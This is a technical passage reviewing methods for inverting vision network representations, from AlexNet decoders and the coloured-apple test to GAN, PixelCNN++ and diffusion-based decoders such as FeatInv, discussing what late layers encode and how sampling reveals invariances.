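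The original paper describes the error at FC6 as roughly twice that at CONV5, but in the follow-up's figures it is about one and a half times as large. In both papers, this is the largest increase among the late layers. After pooling, CONV5 has 9,216 activations arranged in a grid of six by six positions, while FC6 has 4,096 with no grid.

The fully connected layers have no spatial grid, but they still encode where objects are. Dosovitskiy and Brox moved an object to different places in a picture and reconstructed each version. FC6 preserved the object's position precisely, and even the reconstructions from the logits shifted visibly when the object moved. Reconstructions from FC7 and especially FC8 tended to become symmetrical, as the expected pre-image should be if a picture and its mirror image have nearly the same code.

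### Whether the decoder causes the blur

To test whether their decoders were too weak, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the same combinations of networks again, but let AlexNet's weights change too. This made each combination an autoencoder, a network trained only to reproduce its input. The autoencoders' reconstructions from CONV5 were almost perfect. Their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurred, but much less than those from the original classifier.

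The decoders can therefore produce sharp pictures, and the layers can hold more detail than the classifier stores in them. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the gap between the two errors to estimate how much information is lost because AlexNet is trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

This estimate is probably too high. An autoencoder learns to encode detail in a form that its own decoder can use, but AlexNet is fixed while its decoder is trained, so its codes may contain detail that the decoder fails to extract. The follow-up provides some evidence of this, since a decoder with more convolutional layers, also trained only on squared pixel error, reduced the error at FC6 from 51% to 46%.

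Some of the loss also comes from the network's design rather than its training. Even the autoencoder had a fairly high error at the first layer, and it did best at the fourth. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute this to the first layer, which moves its filters four pixels at a time and then pools the result. When they removed the four-pixel step, the autoencoders' error fell considerably.

### The coloured apple

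A decoder could reproduce the right colours by inferring them from the class. For example, a decoder trained on many apples might colour any apple red. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox shifted the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. In the published paper, AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate with 93% confidence, the green one as a Granny Smith with 99%, and the blue one as a croquet ball with 96%.

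The reconstructions from the logits had the right colour in all three cases. A decoder could hardly have produced blue based only on the apples in its training images, so the logits must contain information about the colour. The changing predictions show that colour helps to distinguish some classes, which explains why a classifier would keep this information.

Dosovitskiy and Brox then reconstructed images from only part of the logits, the network's 1,000 class scores. In one test they kept the five highest scores and set the other 995 to zero, and in another they set the top five to zero and kept the rest. The quality of the reconstruction depended mainly on the 995 lower scores. They connect this with what Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues call dark knowledge, the idea that the small probabilities of the classes a network does not choose carry more information than its prediction.

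The comparison is somewhat unfair because the top five scores are only five numbers out of 1,000. A code with 995 zeros is also unlike anything the decoder was trained on, which may partly explain a poor reconstruction. The test also used only one photograph. There is good evidence that the logits contain colour, but it is less certain how the information divides between high and low scores.

### Why the search lost colour and position

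Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same fully connected layers look sharper than the decoder's, but the colours and positions of objects are wrong. The two results are compatible for the same reason as in the two-pixel example. Their method searches for any reasonably smooth image with nearly the right code, and many such images have the wrong colours. The decoder estimates what a natural image with that code looks like, and among natural images the code is quite informative about colour and position.

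The search may add to the problem by minimising the total distance between two codes, which depends most on the activations that differ most. If the lower class scores encode the colour, as the apple test suggests, an image could have the wrong colour and still have a very similar code. The search left 9% of the typical distance at the logits and 19% at FC6, and that remainder may contain some of the missing colour. A decoder can learn to amplify such small differences.

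The decoder has the opposite weakness, which is that its pictures do not match the code. At FC6, the error in code was 79% for the larger squared-error decoder in the follow-up and 19% for the search. In the two-pixel example, the average of the pre-images is itself a pre-image only because the code is a simple sum. AlexNet's layers are not linear, so a blurred average of many photographs produces different activations from any of those photographs. When the researchers fed a decoder's output back into AlexNet, decoded the new code and repeated the cycle, the pictures quickly drifted from the original.

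A decoder's output is a poor guide to a layer's invariances because it shows what the natural images with a given code have in common and blurs their differences. Different restarts of a search can reveal those differences, although some of the resulting images may be unnatural.

### Altered codes

If changing part of a code has no effect on the reconstruction, the decoder does not use that part. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this idea to find out how AlexNet stores information about a picture.

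One test made the codes binary by replacing all the non-zero activations with the same positive number, chosen to keep the overall length of the code vector unchanged. Activations are zero or positive in every layer except the logits, so this left only two values. The change barely affected reconstructions from FC7 and had even less effect at FC6. Nearly everything the decoder recovered from FC6 was therefore in the pattern of which activations were non-zero. FC6 has 4,096 activations, so recording that pattern takes at most 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. The paper concludes that the pattern contains virtually all the information about the image. However, the test covers only what this decoder could extract, and its reconstructions from FC6 were already blurry before the codes were made binary.

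Setting a random half of the activations to zero worsened the reconstructions more than making the activations binary. This is surprising for FC6 and FC7, because AlexNet was trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations in those layers to zero. When Dosovitskiy and Brox combined the two changes in FC6 and FC7, zeroing a random half of the activations and making the rest binary made the reconstructions substantially worse, but zeroing the smaller half of the non-zero activations instead made them only slightly worse. They suggest that an activation's size indicates how important it is, even though its exact value adds little to the reconstruction.

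The autoencoders had the same architecture as AlexNet, but their codes were very sensitive to all these changes. AlexNet's training, which combined classification with dropout, therefore caused it to store a picture as a pattern of active and inactive units.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also mixed the codes of two pictures in varying proportions. Mixtures of CONV5 codes produced an overlay of the two pictures, like a double exposure. With FC6, one picture changed smoothly into the other. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the smooth changes as evidence of the decoder's learned image prior. A mixed code need not belong to any photograph, but the decoder has learned to produce natural-looking images from whatever it receives, so the smooth changes don't establish that FC6 organises pictures by content.

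Random codes gave more direct evidence of the prior. The researchers drew each activation independently from the values it takes on real pictures. The images decoded from random CONV5 codes resembled abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers looked fairly realistic, even though no original picture existed.

### Colours that the features lack

In the published version of the paper, one decoder must have invented the colours in its output. Dosovitskiy and Brox converted photographs to grey, computed HOG descriptors from them, and trained the decoder to predict the original colour photographs. HOG records only the directions of edges, and descriptors computed from grey photographs can't contain any colour.

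The reconstructions were nevertheless in colour, and the colours were often right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees. The decoder had evidently learned in training to associate the texture of grass with green. In other cases, such as pictures of people, it left areas grey, and occasionally it produced a wrong colour. Something like clothing would be grey in the expected pre-image, because the average of many different colours is close to grey.

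The decoder also reconstructed overall brightness well, which is odd because HOG is normalised to remove it. The researchers tested whether a trace of the original brightness had survived the normalisation by making the input ten times brighter and ten times darker. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder must have inferred the brightness from context, for example by adding up changes between dark and light across the picture.

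When inverting HOG, the decoder had a pixel error of 24% of the average distance between pictures, compared with 61% for the earlier trained model of Vondrick and colleagues and 63% for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. Some of that advantage may come from what the decoder learned about images in general during training, rather than from better use of the descriptor, so a low pixel error can't establish how much information about the image a code contains.

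Changing the input and checking whether the reconstruction changes too is a better test of what a representation encodes than judging whether a single reconstruction is convincing. The reconstruction from AlexNet's logits turned blue when the apple in the input did, so the logits encode colour. Making the photograph ten times brighter did not change its reconstruction from HOG, so HOG does not encode brightness.

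### Chained decoders for transformers

Training a decoder for every layer of a large modern network takes a lot of compute. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) developed a modular method in *Inverting Visual Representations with Detection Transformers*, since revised and retitled. They divide the network into stages and train one inverse module per stage to predict the stage's input from its output. To reconstruct a picture from a late stage, they run the inverse modules in reverse order back to the pixels.

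The saving grows with the number of stages. If a separate decoder has to be as deep as all the stages it undoes, the four decoders for a four-stage network together need the equivalent of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 modules. The chain needs only four modules and also provides reconstructions from every stage.

They first inverted the Detection Transformer (DETR), which finds and names the objects in a picture. Its convolutional network produces a feature map, and a transformer then relates regions of the picture and combines information about each object. The revised paper also applies the method to the Vision Transformer (ViT).

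A chain does not return the expected pre-image, however, because each module returns the average input of its own stage and the next module processes that average as if it were a real code. Suppose that, given a late code, an earlier activation is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The inverse module outputs 1, a value that may never occur in a real picture, and the next module has not been trained to handle it. These errors can build up along the chain.

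This may explain why the pixel errors at DETR's late stages were higher than those of a uniform grey image. A decoder trained directly on pixels should not have a higher error than the grey image on average, because it could ignore the code and return the mean. The high error therefore reflects the chain more than the information left in DETR, and the recognisable objects in the same reconstructions show that some information survived.

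Rathjens and colleagues conclude from these reconstructions that DETR preserves the shapes of objects in their context and that its layers are correlated with one another. They also recoloured objects in the input, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox had done with the apple, and found DETR robust to the change. If a recoloured object returns to its usual colour in the reconstruction, a late stage may have discarded the unusual colour, or an inverse module trained on ordinary photographs may have replaced it with the typical one. AlexNet's logits kept the apple's blue, so late layers don't always lose colour, but AlexNet and DETR differ in design, task and decoder.

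### Comparing networks by their reconstructions

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares several vision transformers with different training goals. For each one, the researchers trained a squared-error decoder on the last layer, using 115,000 photographs. They mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with captions, while SigLIP 2 was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of pictures, among other tasks.

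SigLIP 2's features gave better reconstructions than SigLIP's at all four image sizes tested. This is probably because of SigLIP 2's extra training tasks, although it also learned from captions in many languages, while SigLIP learned only from English ones. Across a wider group of encoders, those trained on image-based tasks again tended to do better than those trained only to match images with captions.

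Larger input images also gave better reconstructions. In the SigLIP models, the number of last-layer activations per pixel stays the same as the image grows, so it can't explain the improvement. For example, a 224 × 224 image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input numbers, and the last layer has 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 activations.

Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by comparing its CLIP or SigLIP 2 code with the original's. This score mostly reflects whether the two pictures have the same content, and it can miss lost detail. Using SigLIP 2 to score reconstructions from its own features is also questionable, but the top scorer was the same with CLIP at every size.

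They also edited codes directly. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and looked for a single matrix that would turn the original code at each position into the recoloured photograph's code at that position. They allowed only matrices that preserve lengths and, like the colour swap, undo themselves when applied twice. For new photographs, decoding the codes edited with this matrix gave nearly the same pictures as decoding the codes of the colour-swapped photographs. SigLIP 2's last layer therefore stores colour in a simple form that is the same at every position.

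A similar experiment gave much the same result as the one with HOG. The researchers fitted a matrix to turn the codes of grey photographs into those of the colour versions. When they applied it to new grey photographs, the decoded images showed plausibly coloured skin, trees, grass and sky, which have fairly predictable colours. The edited codes already contained these colours, so the decoder did not have to infer them. The colour information came from the pictures used to fit the matrix, since the new grey photographs had none.

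Such rankings depend on the decoder and the score. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) compared several existing decoders on five networks. With every decoder, PSNR was lowest for SigLIP 2, followed by DINOv3 and then the convolutional network ConvNeXt, so that part of the order is fairly robust. LPIPS depended far more on the decoder than on the network. For ConvNeXt, it fell from 0.648 with one decoder to 0.201 with another, whereas the five networks differed by less than 0.1 with any single decoder. Between the same two decoders, ConvNeXt's PSNR rose only from 20.9 to 21.9 decibels.

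*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports better reconstructions from MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture, than from DINOv2 or SigLIP 2. This again suggests that networks keep more detail when their training task requires it. But the decoders also learned to make realistic pictures, and the reconstruction score compares the statistics of whole collections of images, so it doesn't establish that each reconstruction recovered the details of its original.

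Perera and colleagues also address a limitation of the expected pre-image. A blurred edge in the average could mean that the edge is soft in every picture with that code, or that it is sharp in each of them but in a different place. To distinguish these cases, they train one network to predict the average and a second to predict how the pictures vary around it, including which neighbouring values vary together. Both networks work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. The predicted variation is small if the edge is always soft and large if its position is uncertain, in which case nearby values change together as the edge moves.

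## Samples from generative decoders and the content of late layers

A generative decoder tries to produce the images that share a code, instead of summarising them with a predicted average or spread. It takes the code and a random input, and each new random input gives another sharp image for the same code. If the expected pre-image of a code is a faint bird facing both ways, a good generative decoder produces a sharp bird every time, facing left in about half of the samples.

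### Reading a set of draws

In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) treat what stays constant across samples for one code as information the layer has preserved, and what changes as information it has discarded. In the example, the species stays the same and the direction varies, so the layer is invariant to mirroring.

The rule assumes that the decoder has learned the true conditional distribution, meaning that it produces each natural image with a given code as often as that image occurs among all natural images with that code. If the decoder draws only left-facing birds, the direction a bird faces will seem to be part of the code even when it isn't. If the decoder ignores half of the code, the layer will seem more invariant than it is.

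Even with a perfect decoder, a feature that appears in every sample for a picture is not necessarily recorded in the code. Every sample for a picture of a fox will have two ears, because nearly every photograph of a fox shows them. Attributing a feature to the code is safer if the feature stays the same across samples for one picture and differs between pictures.

Drawing samples has a price in pixel error. Let m be the expected pre-image, x the original and x′ a draw. Given the code, x and x′ are independent and have the same distribution, so

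E‖x − x′‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x′ − m‖² = 2 · E‖x − m‖²

A decoder that samples perfectly from the images consistent with a code has exactly twice the expected squared error of one that outputs their average, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that producing outputs distributed like natural images never requires a larger increase in error. A sampler that scores slightly below a blurry decoder may therefore be recovering just as much information from the code.

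According to a theorem in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2022), a decoder samples from the true conditional distribution if every output has exactly the right code and the outputs for all codes taken together are distributed exactly like natural images. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs, but researchers can check the two conditions. They can test the first by feeding the outputs back through the classifier. For the second, they usually compute the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of a collection of outputs with those of a collection of photographs. A lower FID means the two collections are more alike.

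In practice, a decoder can nearly pass both checks and still fail in the way that matters most here. Ohayon and colleagues give an example in which the "images" are points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and the code is a point's horizontal position y. Their decoder has no random input and always returns

(y, √(1 − y²) · sin(50y))

The code is always right, and the outputs trace a wave so tight that it nearly fills the disc. By the usual statistics, 1,000 outputs look almost like 1,000 random points, but the decoder gives only one output per code. Someone applying the rule would therefore conclude that the code determines the vertical position, when it only limits the position's range.

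Trained networks can behave similarly. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. When Ohayon and colleagues trained a GAN to fill in missing parts of faces, changing the random input barely changed the output. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) argues that practical samplers will usually compromise on either matching the code or producing realistic images, because the true distribution is hard to learn.

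### Early samplers

The most direct way to learn a distribution is to maximise the probability the model assigns to real examples. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, did this with PixelCNN++, which generates an image one pixel value at a time, from left to right and top to bottom. Each value depends on the code and the values already generated, and training minimises −E[ log p(x | Φ(x)) ]. A squared-error decoder is the special case in which p is a Gaussian with the same fixed variance for every pixel.

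The inverted classifiers were small, with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and the logits. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and samples from the second differed mainly in fine detail. Samples from the fully connected layer varied much more but kept the colours, the structure of objects and the texture of the scene.

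A second experiment shows that averaged reconstructions can hide information a layer retains. Nash and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits that were shifted, rotated and distorted on a larger canvas. One classifier used global max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each channel and discards its position. Squared-error reconstructions from its fully connected layer were very blurry, but the samples were sharp digits in different places that shared the original's style and rotation. Nash and colleagues estimated that the pooling had removed about 4.5 nats (6.5 bits) of information, roughly enough to pick one of 90 equally likely positions.

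PixelCNN++ assigns an explicit probability to every image, so it also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between image and code:

I(x; Φ(x)) ≥ H(x) + E[ log p(x | Φ(x)) ]

where H(x) is the entropy of the images. The bound fell most between the first and second convolutional layers, although the samples only began to look very different later on. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. Premkumar (2025), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, found something similar in models that generate pixels, which devote a large share of their information to small-scale detail that is mostly unrelated to the class. A layer can thus lose a great deal of information before a person notices any change.

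The bound also rose and then fell as a digit classifier with ReLU was trained, which supports the disputed claim of information bottleneck theory that training includes a compression phase. But the bound also depends on how well PixelCNN++ fits the codes, so it can change even when the quantity it bounds does not.

Nash and colleagues fed their decoder's CIFAR-10 samples back through the classifier and compared the resulting codes with the original. Samples for the first layer were about ten times closer to the original code than the nearest training image was. At the fully connected layer, a typical sample was farther from the original code than the nearest training image was (0.74 against 0.53). Some of the variation at that layer must therefore be decoder error, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well their model fits the true distribution.

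Rombach and colleagues made larger images practical by sampling in a compressed space. They trained an autoencoder that encodes an image as 128 numbers, z̄, and decodes them back into an image. They then trained an invertible network t, given the classifier's code Φ(x), to convert z̄ into a vector v that looks like standard Gaussian noise. This vector represents whatever the code leaves out. To sample an image, they drew a random v, ran the network backwards to get z̄ = t⁻¹(v | Φ(x)), and decoded z̄.

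A generative decoder produced 250 samples for each of 100 faces at several layers of FaceNet, a face recognition network. The variance between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more at deeper layers, which makes sense for a network that has to recognise people from any angle. Samples of faces with glasses kept the glasses at every layer. In a separate test, editing a face to add or remove glasses changed FaceNet's output considerably, so the network probably encodes glasses as part of a person's identity.

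Rombach and colleagues also gave an ordinary ResNet-50 pictures of pure texture and decoded the layer before the logits. The samples were convincing pictures of the class with that texture. This supports the view that such classifiers rely heavily on texture. Samples from a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures did not show the same bias. The decoder must also have invented some of the content, such as an animal's body when the input was only a patch of fur.

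### Decoding the logits with a GAN

Reconstructing an image from the logits is a hard test for a decoder, because they reduce the whole image to 1,000 numbers. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) inverted them with a modified BigGAN, a large image-generating GAN, in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*. BigGAN's generator normally receives a class label and random numbers. The team replaced the label with the logits, which set the scale and offset of each channel throughout the generator, and kept 120 random numbers for variety.

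The discriminator gives each image x and logit vector z a score:

D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x)

Here Ψ(x) is a vector of features that the discriminator computes from the image, and w₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The w₁ term measures whether the image looks real, and the W₂ term measures whether it fits the logits. The training does not compare the output with the original pixel by pixel.

Teterwak and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of three ImageNet classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-152, an adversarially trained ResNet-152, and Inception-V3. All the images were 64 by 64 pixels. The reconstructions generally preserved the colours, textures and background of the original, and the main object was usually recognisable. They did not preserve left-right orientation, exact positions, background details or the number of objects. For example, the reconstruction of a picture of several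 hockey players might show a different number of players.

The classifiers' training may explain some of these losses, since it included mirrored and shifted copies of pictures. The result for position is compatible with Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that AlexNet's logits change when an object moves, because a code can record an object's rough position without recording its exact position.

Changing the random input while keeping the logits fixed mostly produced small changes in shape, pose, size and position. Many samples were mirrored left to right, but none of the typical changes turned a picture upside down. The mirrored samples are good evidence that the classifiers are invariant to mirroring, as we would expect them to learn to be. The features that stayed fixed are harder to interpret, because GANs tend to produce too little variation. Teterwak and colleagues warn that the generator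 may miss subtle invariances if the discriminator hasn't learned to detect them.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Four people saw 64 original pictures, each with two reconstructions, and chose the closer one. They chose the adversarially trained ResNet's reconstruction over the ordinary ResNet's 76.5% of the time. Between the ordinary ResNet and Inception-V3, the split was 52.7% to 47.3%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few judgements.

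For the two ResNets, the researchers also fed each reconstruction back to the network that had produced the logits, using 500 pictures from 50 classes. The last two columns show how often the network gave the reconstruction the same class as the original.

| Classifier | LPIPS | Same class, original classified correctly | Same class, original misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 0.3138 | 54% | 35% |
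| ResNet-152, ordinary | 0.3755 | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 0.3881 | | |

LPIPS scores match the judges' assessment of the two ResNets, but the metric isn't always reliable here. It gave a slightly better score (0.3092) to an older decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, even though people preferred the new one 87.5% of the time. The older decoder had been trained to minimise a distance very similar to LPIPS.

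Adversarial training also smooths a classifier's gradients, which helps methods that search for a matching image. The decoder does not use these gradients, so they can't explain why it reconstructs images better from the adversarially trained network. That network's logits must either contain more information about the image or store the information in a form that is easier to decode.

The class agreement is a more serious problem for the sampling test. The logits determine the predicted class, so every true pre-image would receive the same class as the original. About half of the reconstructions received a different class, even when the network had classified the original correctly. Agreement on the other half is far better than chance with 1,000 classes, but many draws are still not close to being pre-images. Differences between draws may therefore come from the generator's mistakes rather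 than the classifier's invariances.

Reconstructions of misclassified pictures looked about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the network had represented the misclassified pictures well but drawn the boundaries between classes badly. The network was also less likely to give these pictures and their reconstructions the same class, which fits this explanation because a small reconstruction error can change the class of a picture near a boundary.

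### Shifting and scaling the logits

Adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits does not change the classifier's probabilities, because the softmax function that computes them cancels it out. Training therefore does not reward storing information in this shift. In the adversarially trained ResNet, however, shifting the logits changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Larger shifts also subtly changed shapes, and in one picture three hockey players merged into one.

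In this network, multiplying the logits by a factor between about 0.5 and 2 also changed contrast and sharpness but barely affected the content. The content therefore depends mainly on the direction of the logit vector. In the ordinary ResNet, scaling affected the content more, changing the shape of a coral reef.

The shift could have been an artifact of the generator, so Teterwak and colleagues tested for it without a generator. They changed the brightness of pictures and measured how the logits responded. The best-fitting shift grew steadily with brightness in the adversarially trained network, but rose and then fell in the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's logits therefore contain information about brightness.

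They also decoded pictures from other datasets, using a classifier and generator trained only on ImageNet. The adversarially trained network gave much better reconstructions of small photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing than the ordinary one. But when they rotated ImageNet pictures by 90 degrees, the animals came out badly distorted, while textures such as undergrowth were reconstructed fairly well. ImageNet contains few sideways animals, so either the classifier failed to encode them or the generator failed to draw them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

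### Diffusion models and pooled codes

Later decoders mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained one to generate images from the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 produces by averaging its last feature map over all positions.

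Bordes and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on class labels with several trained without labels. Samples from the classifier's code varied more than samples from the others, especially in the background and the style of the object. But the classifier's samples did reflect changes made to the object's size in the input, to the background colours and to whether the picture was grey.

For each sample, 50,000 validation pictures were ranked by how close their codes were to the sample's own. With the label-free networks, the original picture had an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16, so it was almost always the closest. With the classifier, its average rank was 5.65. That is still very high among 50,000 pictures, but the less exact match may account for part of the extra variation in the classifier's samples.

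### FeatInv

Averaging a feature map over its positions removes the layout, so *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) decodes the last feature map before this averaging. For ResNet50, this map has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the input picture.

The decoder builds on MiniSD, a pretrained diffusion model that generates 256 by 256 pixel images from text, and keeps its weights fixed. An add-on called ControlNet contains trainable copies of some of MiniSD's blocks. A small convolutional network enlarges the feature map to 32 by 32 positions and passes it to these copies, whose outputs are added to those of the original blocks. The weights on these connections start at zero, so the add-on has no effect on MiniSD's output when training begins. The text prompt is always the same generic request for a high-quality, detailed and professional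 image.

The decoder was trained only to predict the noise in noisy photographs, given each photograph's feature map. Training took three passes through ImageNet, or about two days on two graphics processors. The decoder's outputs were never run back through the classifier during training, so any match between the feature maps of a generated image and the original photograph is a by-product of learning to predict noise.

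Neukirch and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt, and the transformer SwinV2 on 10 validation pictures from each ImageNet class. For comparison, they trained a second set of decoders on the averaged feature maps. Similarity in the table is the median cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed feature vectors at the same position, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

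| Network | Input to the decoder | Similarity | Same top class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Full feature map | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Full feature map | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Full feature map | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | Average over positions | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Average over positions | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Average over positions | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

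Reconstructions from the full feature maps of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the originals in content, layout, colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 had the right layout and usually the right kind of object, but often the wrong colours and textures.

The class agreement shows little about detail, because a class name alone does about as well as a feature map on this test. When MiniSD was given only the name of a class, the three networks recognised that class in 68 to 72% of the images. The resemblance in layout and colour is better evidence, since a class name could not have supplied it.

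The codes also match only loosely. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.61 means a relative squared error of 78%, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's search reached errors of 10 to 20% on AlexNet. However, the reconstructions do not depend on peculiarities of one classifier. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 assigned the original class to reconstructions from ResNet50's features about as often as ResNet50 did.

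Neukirch and colleagues conclude that averaged features are too coarse for studying a model's structure. The decoder is another likely cause of the low scores in the bottom half of the table. All three networks compute their class scores from the averaged features, so a true pre-image of these features would always get the original class. The decoder's samples got that class only about a fifth of the time, so the decoder failed to use information that the features certainly contained. Bordes and colleagues got much closer matches from averaged features with a different diffusion model.

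The contrast between ResNet50 and the two newer networks is also hard to attribute to architecture. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and finer classes may require more detail. The networks also received images of different sizes. Training the same ResNet50 design with a newer procedure raised the similarity from 0.40 to 0.50, so training plays a part.

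The samples also depend on the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the diffusion model. Neukirch and colleagues used a scale of 1.75 for the full feature maps and 8 for the averaged ones because these values gave the best FID. A high scale makes images more typical and less varied, so the samples no longer follow the distribution that the model has learned. According to Premkumar, guidance acts mainly early in the process, when the model determines the content of the image. A feature that stays constant across strongly guided samples may therefore do so because of the guidance.

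### Editing a feature map

FeatInv can also show what a component of a feature map represents. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's features for indigo buntings, a blue bird, into three components. They reduced one component at a time to a quarter of its strength, decoded the feature map before and after the change with the same random input, and compared the two images pixel by pixel. The median difference over five random inputs mapped the affected regions. One component corresponded to the sky and background, another to the bird's head and breast, and the third to branches and leaves.

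Using the same random input is essential, because variation between draws would otherwise hide the effect. The method still requires a decoder that can handle altered codes. Weakening a component worked better than strengthening it, possibly because stronger activations fall outside the range in the decoder's training data.

They also mixed the feature maps of two pictures. Replacing one region of a map changed mainly the corresponding region of the image, so positions in the last feature map still correspond closely to positions in the picture. Blending two whole maps sometimes put the object from one picture in front of the background from the other. The match between codes was typically worst for equal blends, which suggests that the average of two feature maps often doesn't correspond to any natural image.

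### Starting from the predicted average

FeatInv begins every image from noise that has nothing to do with the features. Perera and colleagues begin from a rough guess instead. Their first two networks supply the average compressed image μ(f) for the features f and a matrix A that describes the spread. A random starting point is then

z₀ = μ(f) + Aε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The spread has covariance AAᵀ. To keep A manageable, each value can vary together only with those at positions in a window of five by five around it.

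This Gaussian is too simple to describe real images, so a third network moves the starting point to a realistic one. It uses flow matching. During training, a straight line connects each starting point z₀ to the compressed version z₁ of the real picture:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁

The network learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ from a point on the line, the time t and the features. To generate an image, the program starts at a new z₀, follows the predicted velocity in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1, and decompresses the result. The network is a modified Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has already learned what images look like from a huge number of pictures.

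Perera and colleagues tested the method on 4,474 ImageNet pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and retrained FeatInv under the same conditions. ConvNeXt and Swin are classifiers. DINOv3 learned from pictures without labels, and SigLIP 2 and PE (Perception Encoder) learned from pictures with text. The last column gives the cosine distance between the original features and those of the reconstruction, where 0 means the two point in the same direction.

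| Network | PSNR, FeatInv | PSNR, new method | LPIPS, FeatInv | LPIPS, new method | Distance in code, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 15.2 | 20.8 | 0.346 | 0.171 | 0.052 |
| Swin | 16.1 | 21.3 | 0.301 | 0.159 | 0.591 |
| DINOv3 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 0.375 | 0.193 | 0.041 |
| SigLIP 2 | 14.5 | 20.2 | 0.391 | 0.197 | 0.282 |
| PE | 16.2 | 21.8 | 0.306 | 0.154 | 0.113 |

The new method scores about 5 decibels higher than FeatInv from the same features, so the features contain considerably more than FeatInv recovers. FeatInv also does not sample from the true distribution, because a perfect sampler can't score more than about 3 decibels below any other decoder. For ConvNeXt, the best decoder in the comparison reached 21.9 decibels, and FeatInv was almost 7 below it. Much of the variation in FeatInv's draws must therefore come from the decoder.

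The new method may err in the opposite direction, with samples that vary too little and make the features look more informative than they are. An image generated in a single step approximates the average and is very blurry, with a PSNR of 21.9 and an LPIPS of 0.421 for ConvNeXt. With 20 evaluations of the network, PSNR falls by only 1.1 decibels, whereas a perfect sampler should lose about 3. The comparison is rough because the network averages compressed images, and decompressing that average doesn't give the true average image.

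In the table, Swin's reconstructions were among the closest in pixels, but their features were far from those of the original images. Every other decoder in the comparison had the same problem with Swin. Its features seem to be unusually sensitive to small differences between pictures.

On ConvNeXt, starting from the predicted average and spread instead of unrelated noise improved LPIPS from 0.197 to 0.171. Most of that improvement remained when the program started from the average plus the same amount of noise everywhere, which gave 0.175. Giving the velocity network access to the features mattered more, since LPIPS rose to 0.212 without it.

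### The uncertainty map

The matrix A also provides a measure of what the features leave open at each place in the image. The standard deviation of the k-th compressed value is

σ_k = √(Σ_j A_kj²)

For example, suppose two neighbouring values have the rows (2, 0) and (1.5, 2) in A. Their standard deviations are 2 and 2.5, and their correlation is 0.6. If they were independent with the same standard deviations, they would cover a region 25% larger. An edge whose position is uncertain produces such correlations.

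These standard deviations can be displayed as an image, called an uncertainty map, which has large values wherever images with these features differ. A reader can then look at one map instead of comparing many samples by eye.

The map is an imperfect measure of invariance. Any error in the predicted average adds to the predicted spread, so a high value can reflect a weak network as well as missing information. The values also describe the compressed image, so they don't translate directly into differences of colour or shape. Perera and colleagues use the map mainly as an input to the velocity network, indicating how much noise it starts with.

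### Where invention begins

The samples give strong evidence that late layers contain more than the class. Several decoders recovered layout and colour from a classifier's last feature map, and these could not come from the class alone. CLIP, which had no access to the features, gave about 80% of the new method's reconstructions the same class it had given the originals, for all five networks, compared with 19 to 27% for squared-error decoders. That agreement could come from the class alone.

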